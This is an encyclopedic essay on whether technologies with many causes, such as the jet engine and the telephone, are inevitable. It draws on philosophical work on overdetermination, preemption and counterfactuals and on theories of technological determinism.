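# Technological Inevitability and Overdetermination: Can Anyone Stop a Technology That Has Many Causes?

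## What it means to call a technology inevitable or overdetermined

Technological inevitability is the idea that a technology would arrive no matter who refused to build it. The usual reason given is that the technology has several causes, any one of which would have been enough. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The idea comes up when people decide whether to build, fund or ban a technology, such as a weapon, a method of editing genes or an artificial intelligence. In everyday speech, people say "If we don't, someone else will." The idea is closely related to technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, largely independent of human choice, and shapes society more than society shapes it.

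The idea is easier to examine if we ask whether the technology would have come anyway if one inventor, firm or state had refused to develop it. The jet engine is a good case because two men in hostile countries each built one within months of the other.

### The jet engine with one inventor missing

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas out the back through a turbine that drives the compressor. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on one in January 1930. Hans von Ohain, a physics student at Göttingen, began thinking about jet propulsion in 1933 and joined the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel in 1936. *Hans J. P. von Ohain* (Sears, 2002) gives the standard account, in which von Ohain's engine ran in March 1937, Whittle's ran a month later, and neither man knew of the other. Heinkel's diaries date the German run to September. Who came first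 is still disputed, but it makes little difference here.

Von Ohain's engine powered the first turbojet flight, on 27 August 1939. Without it, the first would probably have been the flight of the Gloster E.28/39 on Whittle's engine, on 15 May 1941, some twenty months later. Germany would still have had a jet fighter, because the Messerschmitt Me 262 flew on a different engine, the Junkers 004. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), the engineer Herbert Wagner had started a separate engine at the Junkers airframe company in 1936, so secretly that the firm's own engine division did not know of it. When the German Air Ministry moved jet work to the engine makers in 1939, most of Wagner's people left, and Junkers started again from scratch with the simplest design it could manage. That design became the 004, and Junkers built about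 5,000 of the production version. None of von Ohain's engines went into production. By the summer of 1944, when the British and German air forces both had jet fighters in service, his absence would have made little visible difference.

Whittle's absence would have made a bigger difference. The first British jet fighters in service used his engine, de Havilland designed its own with full access to his company's results, and General Electric began by copying an engine brought from Britain in 1941. In the United States, Vladimir Pavlecka had worked on a gas turbine at Douglas since 1933, but neither Douglas nor the Navy nor the Army wanted a jet, and Lockheed's own engine would not start. So without Whittle, the British and American jets would have come years later, though the German ones would still have been built.

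At least, they remain if the German work was independent. The British government published Whittle's patent in 1931. According to the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*, German officials in London bought copies and sent them to research institutes and aircraft firms. Ian Whittle, a member of the inventor's family, compiled the chronology, so it is not a neutral source. Mortimer, in *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, suspects that the patent was common gossip among the professors at Göttingen, but cites no document that ties it to von Ohain's first ideas. Von Ohain did read the patent in 1935, when his lawyer found it, and had to narrow his own claims as a result. He said it looked like an idea nobody was seriously pursuing, and that his own design differed from it in almost every respect. He had an interest in saying so, but the two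 layouts really were different, and the engine that Germany mass-produced had a different type of compressor from either man's.

Engineers would therefore very likely have built a turbojet by the mid-1940s without von Ohain, and would probably have done so without Whittle. The conclusion about Whittle would be weaker if someone showed that his 1930 patent had prompted the German projects.

### Overdetermination and joint causation

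An outcome is overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each sufficient to produce it without the others. The stock example is two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same instant. Either rock would have broken it. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, sets this beside the lighting of a match, which needs both the strike and the oxygen. The match is a case of joint causation: several causes produce an outcome together, and none of them is sufficient alone. In logical shorthand, with E for the outcome and A and B for the causes,

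- overdetermination: E if A **or** B;
- joint causation: E if A **and** B.

If A is one of several causes that could each produce E alone, E still happens without A, and a person who wants to stop E has to block every cause. If E happens only when all its causes are present, removing A prevents it, and the person needs to block only the easiest cause.

Real technologies mix the two. Whittle could not have produced the jet engine alone. He needed two bankers willing to back a speculative project, a turbine manufacturer to build the engine and, later, alloys that could stand the heat. Von Ohain needed a mechanic named Max Hahn and Heinkel's money. Each man was part of a route, a set of actors, resources and knowledge sufficient to produce the technology, so the logical form is closer to "(A and B and C) or (D and E and F)". Multiple routes can overdetermine a technology, but individuals alone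 almost never do, so showing that there were two inventors is not enough to show that there were two routes.

The natural test for whether something was a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test fails when two rocks hit a window and either alone would have broken it, because it implies that neither throw broke the window. It also fails when there is a backup. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator, one fires, and the other sees this and lowers his gun. The shot killed the dictator, but without it the other assassin would have killed him. Philosophers call this preemption, and it fits most races to invent better than the two rocks do, because someone usually finishes first.

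The simple test therefore fails as a theory of causes. It is still the right test for someone deciding whether to refuse, because that person needs to know what refusing would change. But people go wrong when they also use it to settle blame. "It would have happened anyway" may be good evidence that refusing is futile, but it is a poor excuse for taking part. Schaffer argues that each rock-thrower is a cause of the broken window and answerable for it, and he doubts that a judge would be swayed by a vandal who denied having done it because there was another rock.

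Whether an outcome counts as overdetermined also depends on how precisely it is described. The philosopher Martin Bunzl held that true overdetermination never happens, because two rocks break a window slightly differently than one would, so both were necessary for the breaking that actually occurred. Schaffer replies that by this standard, a dog baying in the distance would be a cause of a murder, since it slightly alters the scene. Schaffer seems right, but Bunzl's point is useful because descriptions of technologies also vary in precision. Whittle was certainly necessary for the exact engine he built. People can make a technology look fragile by describing it in that much detail, or inevitable by describing it vaguely ("faster aircraft of some sort").

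Jaegwon Kim objected that overdetermination must be very rare, because two rocks would hit a window together only through conspiracy or coincidence. Schaffer answers with one large rock whose eastern and western halves are each big enough to break the window. The halves arrive together because they are stuck together, so no coincidence is needed.

Whittle and von Ohain seem to have reached the turbojet by routes that were not fully independent. *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (Budrass 2018) reviews two rival histories of the turbojet, by Edward Constant and Hermione Giffard. Constant's explanation is that by 1930 research in aerodynamics already suggested that propellers would lose much of their efficiency at high speed, although they still worked well at the speeds aircraft then flew. He counts four people who knew the aerodynamics and had no stake in piston engines: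 Whittle, von Ohain, Wagner and the German official Helmut Schelp. Giffard argues that the familiar story of just two inventors took shape after the war in the United States, where the military had taken in much of the German work and had reason to play it up. Four people make a stronger case for inevitability than two, but all four drew on the same body of theory. That theory is a common cause, meaning a condition on which several apparently independent routes all depend. Without any one of the four, three would still have been pursuing the turbojet, but without the aerodynamics quite possibly none would have.

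### The looser sense, from Freud and Althusser

In ordinary writing, "overdetermined" often means only that something had many causes. Sigmund Freud used the word in the 1890s, and *Over determination*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of psychoanalysis No Subject, describes one of his meanings as an accumulation of causes "whose combination is the necessary condition" of a symptom. For example, a patient might fall ill from the combination of a vulnerable constitution and several shocks.

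In *Contradiction and Overdetermination*, the French Marxist Louis Althusser (1962) applied the term "overdetermination" to politics to explain why revolution succeeded in Russia and not in more industrial countries. He argued that the basic conflict between classes could not bring about a revolution by itself. In Russia it coincided with a half-feudal countryside, huge modern factories, a divided ruling class, a lost war, a revolutionary elite schooled in exile and even some help from the British and French bourgeoisie, and all of these had to "fuse". Althusser admitted that he did not much like the term but used it because he had no better one.

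Both men were describing joint causation, or something very near it. On Althusser's account, there might have been no revolution in 1917 if the war or the exiles had been missing. An engineer who calls a technology overdetermined means something close to the opposite, that it would have come anyway. When all the causes of an outcome had to be present, a long list of them makes the outcome more fragile, since there are more places where it could have failed. It is easy to confuse the two senses by listing the many causes of the jet engine (new aerodynamics, rearmament, better alloys, ambitious young men), calling it overdetermined, and concluding that no one could have prevented it. That conclusion depends on whether each cause would have been enough without the rest, which the number of causes doesn't show.

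### Possible, invented, widely used, desirable

Calling a technology "inevitable" can mean several different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Clemson University lecture notes on the historian David Nye list separate questions about the genetic engineering of children: is it possible, will anyone want to develop it and find the money, will governments regulate it, and will people choose to use it?

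To call a technology possible is to make a claim about nature. When Douglas sent Pavlecka's engine proposal to Pratt & Whitney in the 1930s, engineers there and at MIT replied that it would not work and would have no use if it did. They were wrong that it would not work, but the United States still did not produce a jet from the proposal.

Saying that someone will invent a technology is a claim about people, money and knowledge, and it doesn't follow that the technology will be widely used. Von Ohain's jet engine flew but never went into production. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) argues that household refrigerators could have run on gas, and that they use electric motors because of the influence the electric power industry had over consumers decades ago.

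Whether the technology is desirable is a question of values, and the other three have no bearing on it. Germany's last jet fighter, the Heinkel He 162, was produced in underground factories, and Budrass notes that thousands of slave workers died building them. Proof that a German jet fighter was bound to appear by 1945 would not make it any more desirable.

### Halting, delaying and redirecting

People who say that a technology would have come anyway usually mean that nobody could have halted it, or kept it from arriving at all over the period in question. A refusal that doesn't halt a technology can still delay it, or redirect it so that it arrives in another form, in other hands or for another use. The Clemson notes add that people can intervene at different stages, by stopping the research, by doing the research but never building the technology, or by building it but never using it.

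Plenty of people delayed the turbojet, and some redirected it, but no one stopped it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) blames the British Air Ministry for the loss of five critical years, though the ministry wasn't trying to hold the technology back and only thought the engine would not be worthwhile. The US Navy redirected work in 1941, when it insisted that Northrop work on a turbine that drove a propeller because it worried that jets would set fire to the wooden decks of its carriers. Hitler both redirected and delayed the Me 262 by ordering it changed from a fighter into a bomber and then changing his mind. According to the magazine's 1982 account, this held back full production until the autumn of 1944, about eight months before the war in Europe ended.

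Even if a technology is certain to be built eventually, refusing to build it may still be worthwhile, because a delay of a few months can matter a great deal.

### Inevitable is not the same as determined

An outcome is inevitable if it would occur by a stated date under every intervention in a stated range, such as changes to the inventors, the budgets or the order of events. Inevitability is therefore a claim about many possible pasts. Determinism, as physicists and philosophers use the word, is the thesis that the state of the whole world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at the next, so a given past has only one future.

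Neither determinism nor inevitability implies the other. In a fully deterministic world, an outcome can still depend on a small detail, such as whether a letter gets lost in the post. The outcome is contingent because a slightly different past would have prevented it, even though the actual past guaranteed it. An outcome can also be nearly inevitable without being determined. David Lewis imagined a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, which goes off if the counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes. Radioactive decay is a matter of chance, so nothing in the past fixes whether the bomb explodes. But if the counter needs only a click or two, the explosion is very nearly certain, whichever atoms happen to decay. Arguments about free will and the laws of physics therefore do not help much in deciding whether a technology was inevitable.

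The development of a technology, unlike a planet's orbit, also depends on what people think of it. MIT Technology Review warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy in which people who believe that a trend is inescapable stop trying to change it, and so it becomes inescapable.

### Who could refuse

"Someone should stop it" needs a someone. A governing body, as the term is used here, is any single organisation able to set rules for developers. Such bodies differ mainly in how far their rules reach:

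- A company board can direct its own staff and money, as Heinkel did when he hired von Ohain.
- A funder, public or private, can set terms for everyone who depends on its money. Whittle's company was short of it for years.
- A state can bind every firm on its territory and can often control what leaves the country.
- A treaty organisation, such as the one that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, can reach across borders, but only as far as its member states have agreed to let it.

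In 1939 the German Air Ministry ordered airframe companies to stop developing jet engines and engine companies to start. It had authority over all German work on the turbojet but none of the British work, and the British ministry likewise had authority only over work in its own country. If either ministry had banned jets, the other country would still have developed them.

Evaluating a claim of inevitability starts with specifying which outcome was inevitable, by what date, and despite whose refusal. A historian can check whether a jet fighter would have been in service by 1945 even if any one inventor had dropped out, but "the jet age was coming" is too vague to check. The next step is to identify what was driving the technology and whether the seemingly separate routes to it were independent or shared a common cause. Only then is it worth calculating what a single refusal would change,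 which may be the timing by a few months or who gets there first. The last step is to compare the result with the record of technologies that people did hold back, because a calculation that makes all restraint look hopeless has probably left something out.

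## How to state an inevitability claim so that it can be tested

"The telephone was inevitable" is hard to refute because it leaves so much open. It could mean that Alexander Graham Bell was bound to invent his instrument, or only that people would sooner or later talk over wires. It gives no date, and no hint of what might have gone differently without preventing the telephone. A version that evidence could count against has to fix the outcome, the date and the range of interventions:

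> E is inevitable by date T, relative to a set of interventions I, if the probability of E by T stays at or above a threshold p under each intervention in I.

In symbols, the claim is P(E by T | do(i)) ≥ p for every i in I. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone makes i happen, rather than just observing that it happened. If a firm gives up on a technology by choice, outsiders may infer that the work was harder than it looked and expect its rivals to struggle too, but a court order to stop would give them no reason to infer this.

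The threshold is set below 1 because almost nothing would meet a threshold of 1. Bakaiev, in a 2019 thesis at Central European University, uses the example of the six assassins who waited for Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in June 1914. Having six assassins made his death more likely than having one, but all six could have failed, and the plot seemed to have collapsed before Gavrilo Princip came across him by chance.

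Making the outcome vaguer, the date later or the set of interventions I smaller can raise the lowest probability but never reduce it. Someone defending a claim of inevitability can therefore escape almost any counterexample by changing one of these three terms. It also matters whether I includes combinations of interventions. If two inventors could each finish alone, the outcome still happens when either is removed but not when both are, so a set that only removes one inventor at a time makes the outcome seem more robust than it is.

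Northcott (2026) argues in *Historical Necessity* that necessity is always relative in this way, and that it belongs to historians' explanations, not to the events they explain. Claims about what would have happened depend on the description, as the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (2016) argues in *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning*, but evidence can still confirm or disconfirm them. So the person asking chooses E, T and I, but the answer depends on the evidence.

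### How finely to describe the outcome

Philosophers have used the two vandals at the window, whom they call Billy and Suzy, to work out many of the problems of description. Besides the case in which both rocks hit together, Bernstein's *A Closer Look at Trumping* describes two variants in which only one rock breaks the window. In early preemption, Suzy sees Billy throw and keeps hold of her rock, though she would have thrown it if he hadn't. In late preemption, both throw, but Billy's rock arrives first and Suzy's passes through the already broken window.

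The window would have broken without Billy in either variant, but the evidence for this is much better when Suzy's rock is already in the air. If she never throws, we have only her word for what she would have done. The evidence differs in the same way for races to invent. Whittle's jet engine flew twenty months after von Ohain's, so historians can examine the backup invention itself. A laboratory that drops a project when a rival publishes leaves only plans and budgets, and its staff may exaggerate how close they were to finishing.

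A backup also protects an outcome only from the time the backup exists. If Suzy throws some time after Billy, his rock has no backup until she does. Bernstein contrasts this with a "smart-but-lazy" rock that lies on the ground and will leap up to break the window on time if the first rock fails. Someone watching would see it do nothing. The closest equivalent in technology is a firm that has finished its drawings and set aside the money, which is a much better backup than a firm that would have to start from scratch.

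How much backup an outcome has depends on how precisely it is described. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, calls an event fragile if even a small change in when or how it happened would have made it a different event. Suppose you shoot a man dead on Tuesday morning, and if you hadn't, one of seven other gunmen would have killed him on Wednesday evening. If his death is very fragile, the Wednesday death would have been a different event, so the actual one had no backup. If it is less fragile, the same death would still have happened on Wednesday, so the other gunmen were its backup.

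Bunzl takes fragility to the limit when he argues that two rocks are joint causes, since he counts any difference in how the glass breaks as making a different event. Lewis thought that this created more problems than it solved. He imagines a firing squad in which eight soldiers shoot and a ninth, gentle soldier does not. If the difference between seven bullets and eight makes a different death, so does the difference between eight and nine, and the gentle soldier caused the death by not firing. He also imagines a man who eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison slightly, so by Bunzl's standard the dinner is a cause of his death.

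To avoid such results, a defender of Bunzl would need one standard of detail for the rocks and a looser one for the dinner, and Lewis knew of no principled way to switch between them. He also doubted that events have a correct degree of fragility. When a singer has laryngitis, people can say that the concert should have been postponed, or that it should have been cancelled and another one scheduled, and mean the same thing. The level of detail is therefore a choice, but it has to be applied consistently. If an admirer of Whittle describes his engine in full detail and everyone else's only as "some jet engine", the admirer will conclude that only Whittle was indispensable.

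Bernstein gives a different answer to Bunzl in *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell Us About Overdetermination*. She calls an effect physically insensitive to a class of causes if changing which of them occur makes no significant physical difference to the effect. Suppose the window has an alarm that sounds if the glass breaks. The glass breaks harder under two rocks than under one, but the alarm sounds the same, so each throw was enough to produce the sound that actually occurred. If the alarm is set to ring louder the harder the window breaks, the loud ring needs both throws, and they are joint causes.

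Bunzl could still reply that the second rock must disturb the sound very slightly. Bernstein concedes this, and admits that the line between significant and insignificant differences is arbitrary. Bunzl can therefore still defend the metaphysical claim, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to build a technology, because no such decision depends on the movement of a few molecules.

A claim about technology can concern whether something happens at all or how much of it happens. "Someone has flown a jet by 1945" is either true or false, and a second successful team doesn't make it truer. The number of jets in service by 1945, however, grows with every extra factory. It is much easier to show that someone would have flown a jet than that there would have been as many jets as there were, and people often mistake proof of the first for proof of the second.

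### The date

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. Intuitively, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Adding a date removes the awkwardness of saying this. The rain kept a fire from happening by the end of January, but not by the end of February.

An inevitability claim is easier to defend when the date it gives is further off. Bakaiev notes that the tensions between the European powers were likely to start a war at some point early in the twentieth century, but not specifically on 28 July 1914. Without a date, the claim becomes trivial. Everyone's death is inevitable in that sense, but Lewis points out that someone who shoots a healthy young person still causes a death that would not otherwise have occurred.

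It makes sense to choose the date that matters to the decision. For a government that feared enemy jets in the Second World War, that date was the end of the war, since delaying the jets until after the war would have been as good as stopping them.

### What the outcome is supposed to survive

Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, treats necessity and contingency as matters of degree. An outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to its initial conditions. This separates contingency from chance, which people often confuse. Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, counts eight uses of the word "contingency", among them chance, free will and unpredictability, and retells the story of a hunter whose well-aimed bullet misses a buck because a breeze has just blown a branch into the bullet's path. Nothing random need have happened,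 but the buck would have died if the breeze had been slightly different.

Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, draws the same idea as a set of timelines running from left to right, with more similar histories drawn closer together. In a deterministic world no line forks and every history is fully determined, but lines that start close together can still spread apart. The outcome is then contingent, because a small change at the start would have led to a very different one. Lines can also converge, which makes the outcome close to inevitable, because most changes would have made little difference in the end. Lines that fork by chance can spread apart or meet again in the same way.

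It is harder to decide which timelines to include. Bouterse includes only those that are historically possible, meaning that the known facts of the period do not rule them out. The fact that there was an attempt on Franz Ferdinand's life on 28 June 1914 does not settle whether he survived it, so a timeline in which he lived is included. A timeline in which Julius Caesar wears a watch breaks no law of physics, but what we know about ancient Rome excludes it. The same rule excludes absurd interventions and keeps those that people at the time could have carried out, even if nobody tried.

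An outcome that survives small changes may not survive large ones. Ben-Menahem's later book distinguishes determinism from stability, the tendency of a system to return to a state after a small disturbance. Farr (2021), in *Review of Causation in Science, by Yemima Ben-Menahem*, gives the example of eyes and wings, which evolution predictably produces through contingent steps. Bernstein's alarm sounds however many rocks are thrown, but if Suzy brings a missile launcher instead, the alarm will probably be destroyed before it can sound. Similarly, evidence that a technology would have survived the loss of any one inventor doesn't show that it would have survived a larger disturbance, such as a worldwide ban.

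The timing of an intervention also matters. Bouterse explains that, on a contingentist view, the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because by 2015 scientists had passed by many of the alternatives. A speaker at the AAP (2026) conference of Australasian philosophers used a similar idea in a rival to Ben-Menahem's account, on which an event becomes inevitable once a full set of causes sufficient for it is in place. This account helps by dating when the outcome became inevitable, but a set of causes that nothing could still interrupt may exist only moments before the event, too late for anyone to use the answer. Adding dates to the interventions gives most of the same benefit, because "ban it before the first prototype" and "ban it after ten thousand are in service" are then different members of I.

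### The telephone at three levels of detail

On 14 February 1876, Bell's lawyer filed a patent application that covered sending speech by wire. The same day, the lawyer of another American inventor, Elisha Gray, filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor was still working on something, and it described apparatus for the same purpose. People often cite the coincidence as proof that the telephone was inevitable. Whether it is depends on which of these claims they mean:

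| Outcome | Date | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Bell produces his telephone | End of 1876 | Bell drops out |
| Someone develops a practical way to send speech by electricity | 1900 | Any one inventor drops out |
| One private company controls the American telephone business through its patents | 1890 | One firm or court decides differently |

The claim that Bell's own telephone was inevitable fails immediately, because it would not have existed without Bell. A more interesting claim is that someone else would have sent intelligible speech by the end of 1876. Gray had a sound design, and when Bell's assistant first heard him over the wire, on 10 March, Bell was using a liquid transmitter much like the one in Gray's caveat. But Gray had not yet built a working telephone, and his backer wanted him to concentrate on telegraphy. He would probably have succeeded within a few years, but quite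 possibly not by the end of 1876.

A patent examiner swore in 1886 that he had shown Bell Gray's caveat, but he had earlier sworn to something different, and Bell denied it. If the examiner did show it to him, Gray was not only a backup to Bell but also a possible cause of Bell's success that March.

The case that the telephone was inevitable by 1900 is much stronger. Bell and Gray had both come to the telephone while trying to send several messages down one wire at once, a problem that telegraph companies would pay to solve. Philipp Reis had shown a device in Frankfurt in 1861 that carried music and, imperfectly, some words. Everyone in a rich and growing industry was unlikely to overlook a workable idea for the 24 years after 1876, so the probability would very likely have stayed above 90 percent whichever inventor had dropped out. The 1876 filings are no evidence about other interventions,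 such as governments forbidding private telephone lines.

The industry was far more contingent. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, entered the telephone business with patents from Gray and Thomas Edison, then agreed in 1879 to leave it. In 1888 the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patents by four votes to three, so a single judge could have ended the monopoly. When the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies started up. In Germany, the postal service ran the telephone from the beginning. The same invention led to different industries under different laws, an example of diverging timelines. People who disagree about whether the telephone was inevitable may be thinking of different rows of the table.

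### Two arguments that leave something out

In *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, Cicero reports an argument meant to prove inevitability by logic alone. It was called the "idle argument" because anyone who accepted it would do nothing at all. According to the argument, you are fated either to recover from an illness or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

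The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He replied that some events are fated together. Even if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he can't have him without sleeping with a woman. Likewise, even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he can't wrestle without an opponent. Calling the doctor may be fated along with the recovery, and may cause it.

In terms of the schema, the argument moves from what will actually happen to what would happen under two interventions, calling a doctor and not calling one. Fate or determinism might supply the premise, but neither justifies that step. The technological version is "if it is coming, it will come whether or not we build it". It would make no sense to say "whether or not anyone builds it", because the technology cannot exist unless someone builds it, just as Oedipus could not be born unless Laius slept with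 a woman. "Whether or not *we* build it" may well be true, but only if someone else would build it, and finding that out takes evidence about them.

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom accepts that funding decisions can change which technologies come first. But he argues that as instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected technology comes to need very little effort to develop, or someone reaches the same capability by an indirect route. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban on one technology can last forever while other research continues, since more and more people will be able to break it.

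Bostrom does not present the conjecture as a certainty. It would be false if some capability were too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or if people never developed one even though research continued. It also applies only if development continues, and it does not address whether force, agreement or catastrophe could halt development. People who shorten it to "everything possible will be built" leave out that condition.

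The conjecture has no deadline either. If a capability is still missing after a thousand years of research, defenders of the conjecture can reply that it is yet to come. The conjecture is also compatible with a ban that delays a dangerous technology by a century, so it does not imply that such a ban would be futile.

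## How to judge what is driving a technology: determinist theories and their critics

If a technology would arrive by a certain date no matter who stopped working on it, something must be driving it. Anyone judging such a claim needs to know what that is, because an intervention that removes one driver may leave another in place. A tax might persuade firms to give up a product they make for profit, but not an army that expects its enemy to build it.

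Theories of technological determinism often treat two separate claims as one. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, distinguishes the claim that technical change is the most important cause of social change from the claim that technical change is autonomous, meaning that social factors do not cause it. A person can believe either claim without the other. For example, the printing press may have transformed Europe even if it would never have existed without Gutenberg. Only the claim about autonomy bears on whether anyone could have stopped the press.

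The political scientist Bruce Bimber (1990) found that writers used "technological determinism" in three senses. In the normative sense, technology seems to run itself because people have let efficiency and productivity replace their other standards. In the unintended-consequences sense, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or can control. In the nomological sense, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology determine what comes next, regardless of what people want. Bimber thought that only the nomological sense was truly technological determinism, since the normative sense puts the cause in people's values, and freely made choices can also have unforeseen effects. But someone deciding whether to try to restrain a technology may find a value that almost everyone holds nearly as hard to change as a law of nature.

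### Internal logic

Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that hand-mills bring a society of feudal lords and steam-mills a society of industrial capitalists. Shaw (1979), in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, thinks Marx meant it. On Shaw's reading, people gradually get better at producing things, until the rules about work and ownership prevent them from using their new abilities. They don't want to give up what they have gained, so they change the rules. The class that wins is the one with both an interest in the change and the power to bring it about.

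MacKenzie thinks the remark about mills misrepresents Marx. It is also poor history, since the historian Marc Bloch found that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because central water mills made it easier to collect dues. Marx also counted workers' skill and knowledge among the "forces of production", as Shaw concedes. In *Capital*, Marx describes the social change as coming before the machines. Merchants turned independent spinners and weavers into employees, who went on using the same wheels and looms. Employers later gathered workers under one roof and divided up their tasks. Skilled workers could still resist, and employers used machines to break that resistance.

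MacKenzie's reading fits the long discussion of machinery in *Capital* better, though plenty of passages support Shaw's. Shaw's reading mostly explains what a new technology does to society and leaves open why anyone had to invent a steam-mill. MacKenzie's reading gives a reason: employers wanted more output and more control over their workers, which would be a weaker reason if the workers owned the mill.

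The French sociologist Jacques Ellul tried to explain how technology could drive itself. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean any method rationally developed to be as efficient as possible, including methods of management and propaganda. He thought technique was self-augmenting because countless technicians make small improvements that combine with one another, and each solution creates a problem that calls for more technique. For example, after John Kay invented the flying shuttle in 1733, weavers used yarn faster than spinners could supply it. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, which gave inventors a reason to build a power loom. Ellul added that people hardly choose between methods once they can measure which is more efficient.

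Ellul's cotton example shows how a bottleneck can direct inventors' attention. But a shortage of yarn mattered only because merchants could sell more cloth, so the sequence also needed a market. Ellul's theory is therefore closest to Bimber's normative sense, in which people's devotion to efficiency drives technology. Van de Poel observes in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* that most professional philosophers of technology have moved away from seeing technology as a single autonomous force, although the view remains common in popular debate.

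The economist Robert Heilbroner made a more careful case. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that societies that want to develop their production must all follow roughly one path, with the steam-mill after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence:

- Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier.
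- Technology advances without great leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700.
- Many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

Heilbroner did not think this was proof, and he looked for deeper reasons why technology should have an order. One was that people can't apply knowledge they don't have. Another was that they can't build what they lack the material competence to make. Hero of Alexandria made a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. An industrial technology also needs many other industries that can adapt to it, and those industries need capital, which takes a long time to accumulate.

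These constraints explain why a technology could not have come much earlier, but not why it had to come when it did, or at all. Hero's toy did not lead to a steam-mill for well over a thousand years, and even after the last prerequisite is in place, somebody still has to want the machine and pay for it. Predictability is also weak evidence that a technology was inevitable, because a forecaster can often predict people's decisions even though they still have a choice.

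Heilbroner admitted much of this. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but they were not widely adopted in either country. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He settled for what William James called "soft determinism". He thought technology looked like an independent force mainly in a particular period, when markets and science had sped it up and public means of controlling it were still rudimentary. So his theory allows that much stronger public control would end this apparent independence.

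If internal logic drives a technology, societies with different politics and little contact should develop it by the same steps in the same order. The lack of contact matters because copying can look just like convergence. Work should also continue when the original sponsor loses interest, since the next step would be obvious to others.

### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, argued that large technological systems are easy to influence when young and gain momentum as they age. By momentum he meant the accumulated weight of equipment, skills, organisations and money. In his chapter in Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), he places the idea between determinism and the view that society shapes technology. In his account, society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, and the balance reverses as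 the system ages.

One of Hughes's examples is the German chemical company BASF, which used a high-pressure process during the First World War to make ammonia, a raw material for explosives. When the war ended, the company still had the plants and the chemists who knew how to run them, so it looked for other things to make, turning first to methanol and then to petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported petrol, and in December 1933 the company, by then part of IG Farben, signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for it. Hughes thought the firm's commitment to the process had helped to draw it towards the regime.

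The political theorist Langdon Winner described a similar process in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In what he called "reverse adaptation", people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, an agency that has rockets but no mission will look for one. Van de Poel reads Winner as attributing technology's apparent autonomy to mistaken ways of thinking about it, which people could correct. Winner did not conclude that technology has a will of its own.

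Momentum makes it hard to time an intervention. David Collingridge (1980) pointed out that people can change a technology easily when it is new, but don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, too much depends on the technology for them to change it easily. Van de Poel suggests delaying the point at which a technology becomes hard to change and using the extra time to experiment.

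Momentum supports claims of inevitability much better for technologies that already exist than for those not yet invented. It can explain why the petrol plants kept running, but not why someone had to discover the process. Even established systems can change direction after a large enough shock, as the American car industry did when oil prices rose in 1973. The typical sign of momentum is that work continues after its original purpose has gone, defended by people whose jobs or investments depend on it.

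### Competition

Some technologies spread because groups that lack them lose to groups that have them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) made this the basis of a theory that he called military-economic adaptationism. It works in four steps:

1. States, firms and other groups compete for territory, customers and security.
2. Certain technologies, and certain ways of organising people to use them, make a group stronger or richer.
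3. Groups that adopt them conquer or outsell the others, who must copy them, find another defence or disappear.
4. After enough rounds, the surviving groups nearly all have those technologies, even if most people would have preferred a world without them.

Nobody has to plan this result. Each group can choose freely, and the competition removes some of the choices afterwards.

Dafoe noted that "technological determinism" is mostly a term critics use to dismiss an opponent. He treated it instead as a family of claims that differ on how independent technology is of human choice and how strongly it shapes society. The claims could be true at one scale and false at another. Determinism is more plausible over large areas and long periods because competitive selection requires time and rivals. A village can ignore a useful weapon for decades if nobody attacks it. Japan's rulers kept most foreigners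 out for more than two centuries, and in 1750 there were few signs that military competition was forcing new technology on the country. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy. Historians who study a single workshop can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who compare continents without either being wrong.

This is the determinists' best mechanism, because it explains how an outcome can survive many individual refusals. But it applies only to technologies that make their owners stronger, and because it works over centuries, it gives little support to claims about the next ten years. It is also easy to abuse, because a historian can always find some advantage in a technology that survived. To avoid this, the advantage has to be measurable before the outcome is known.

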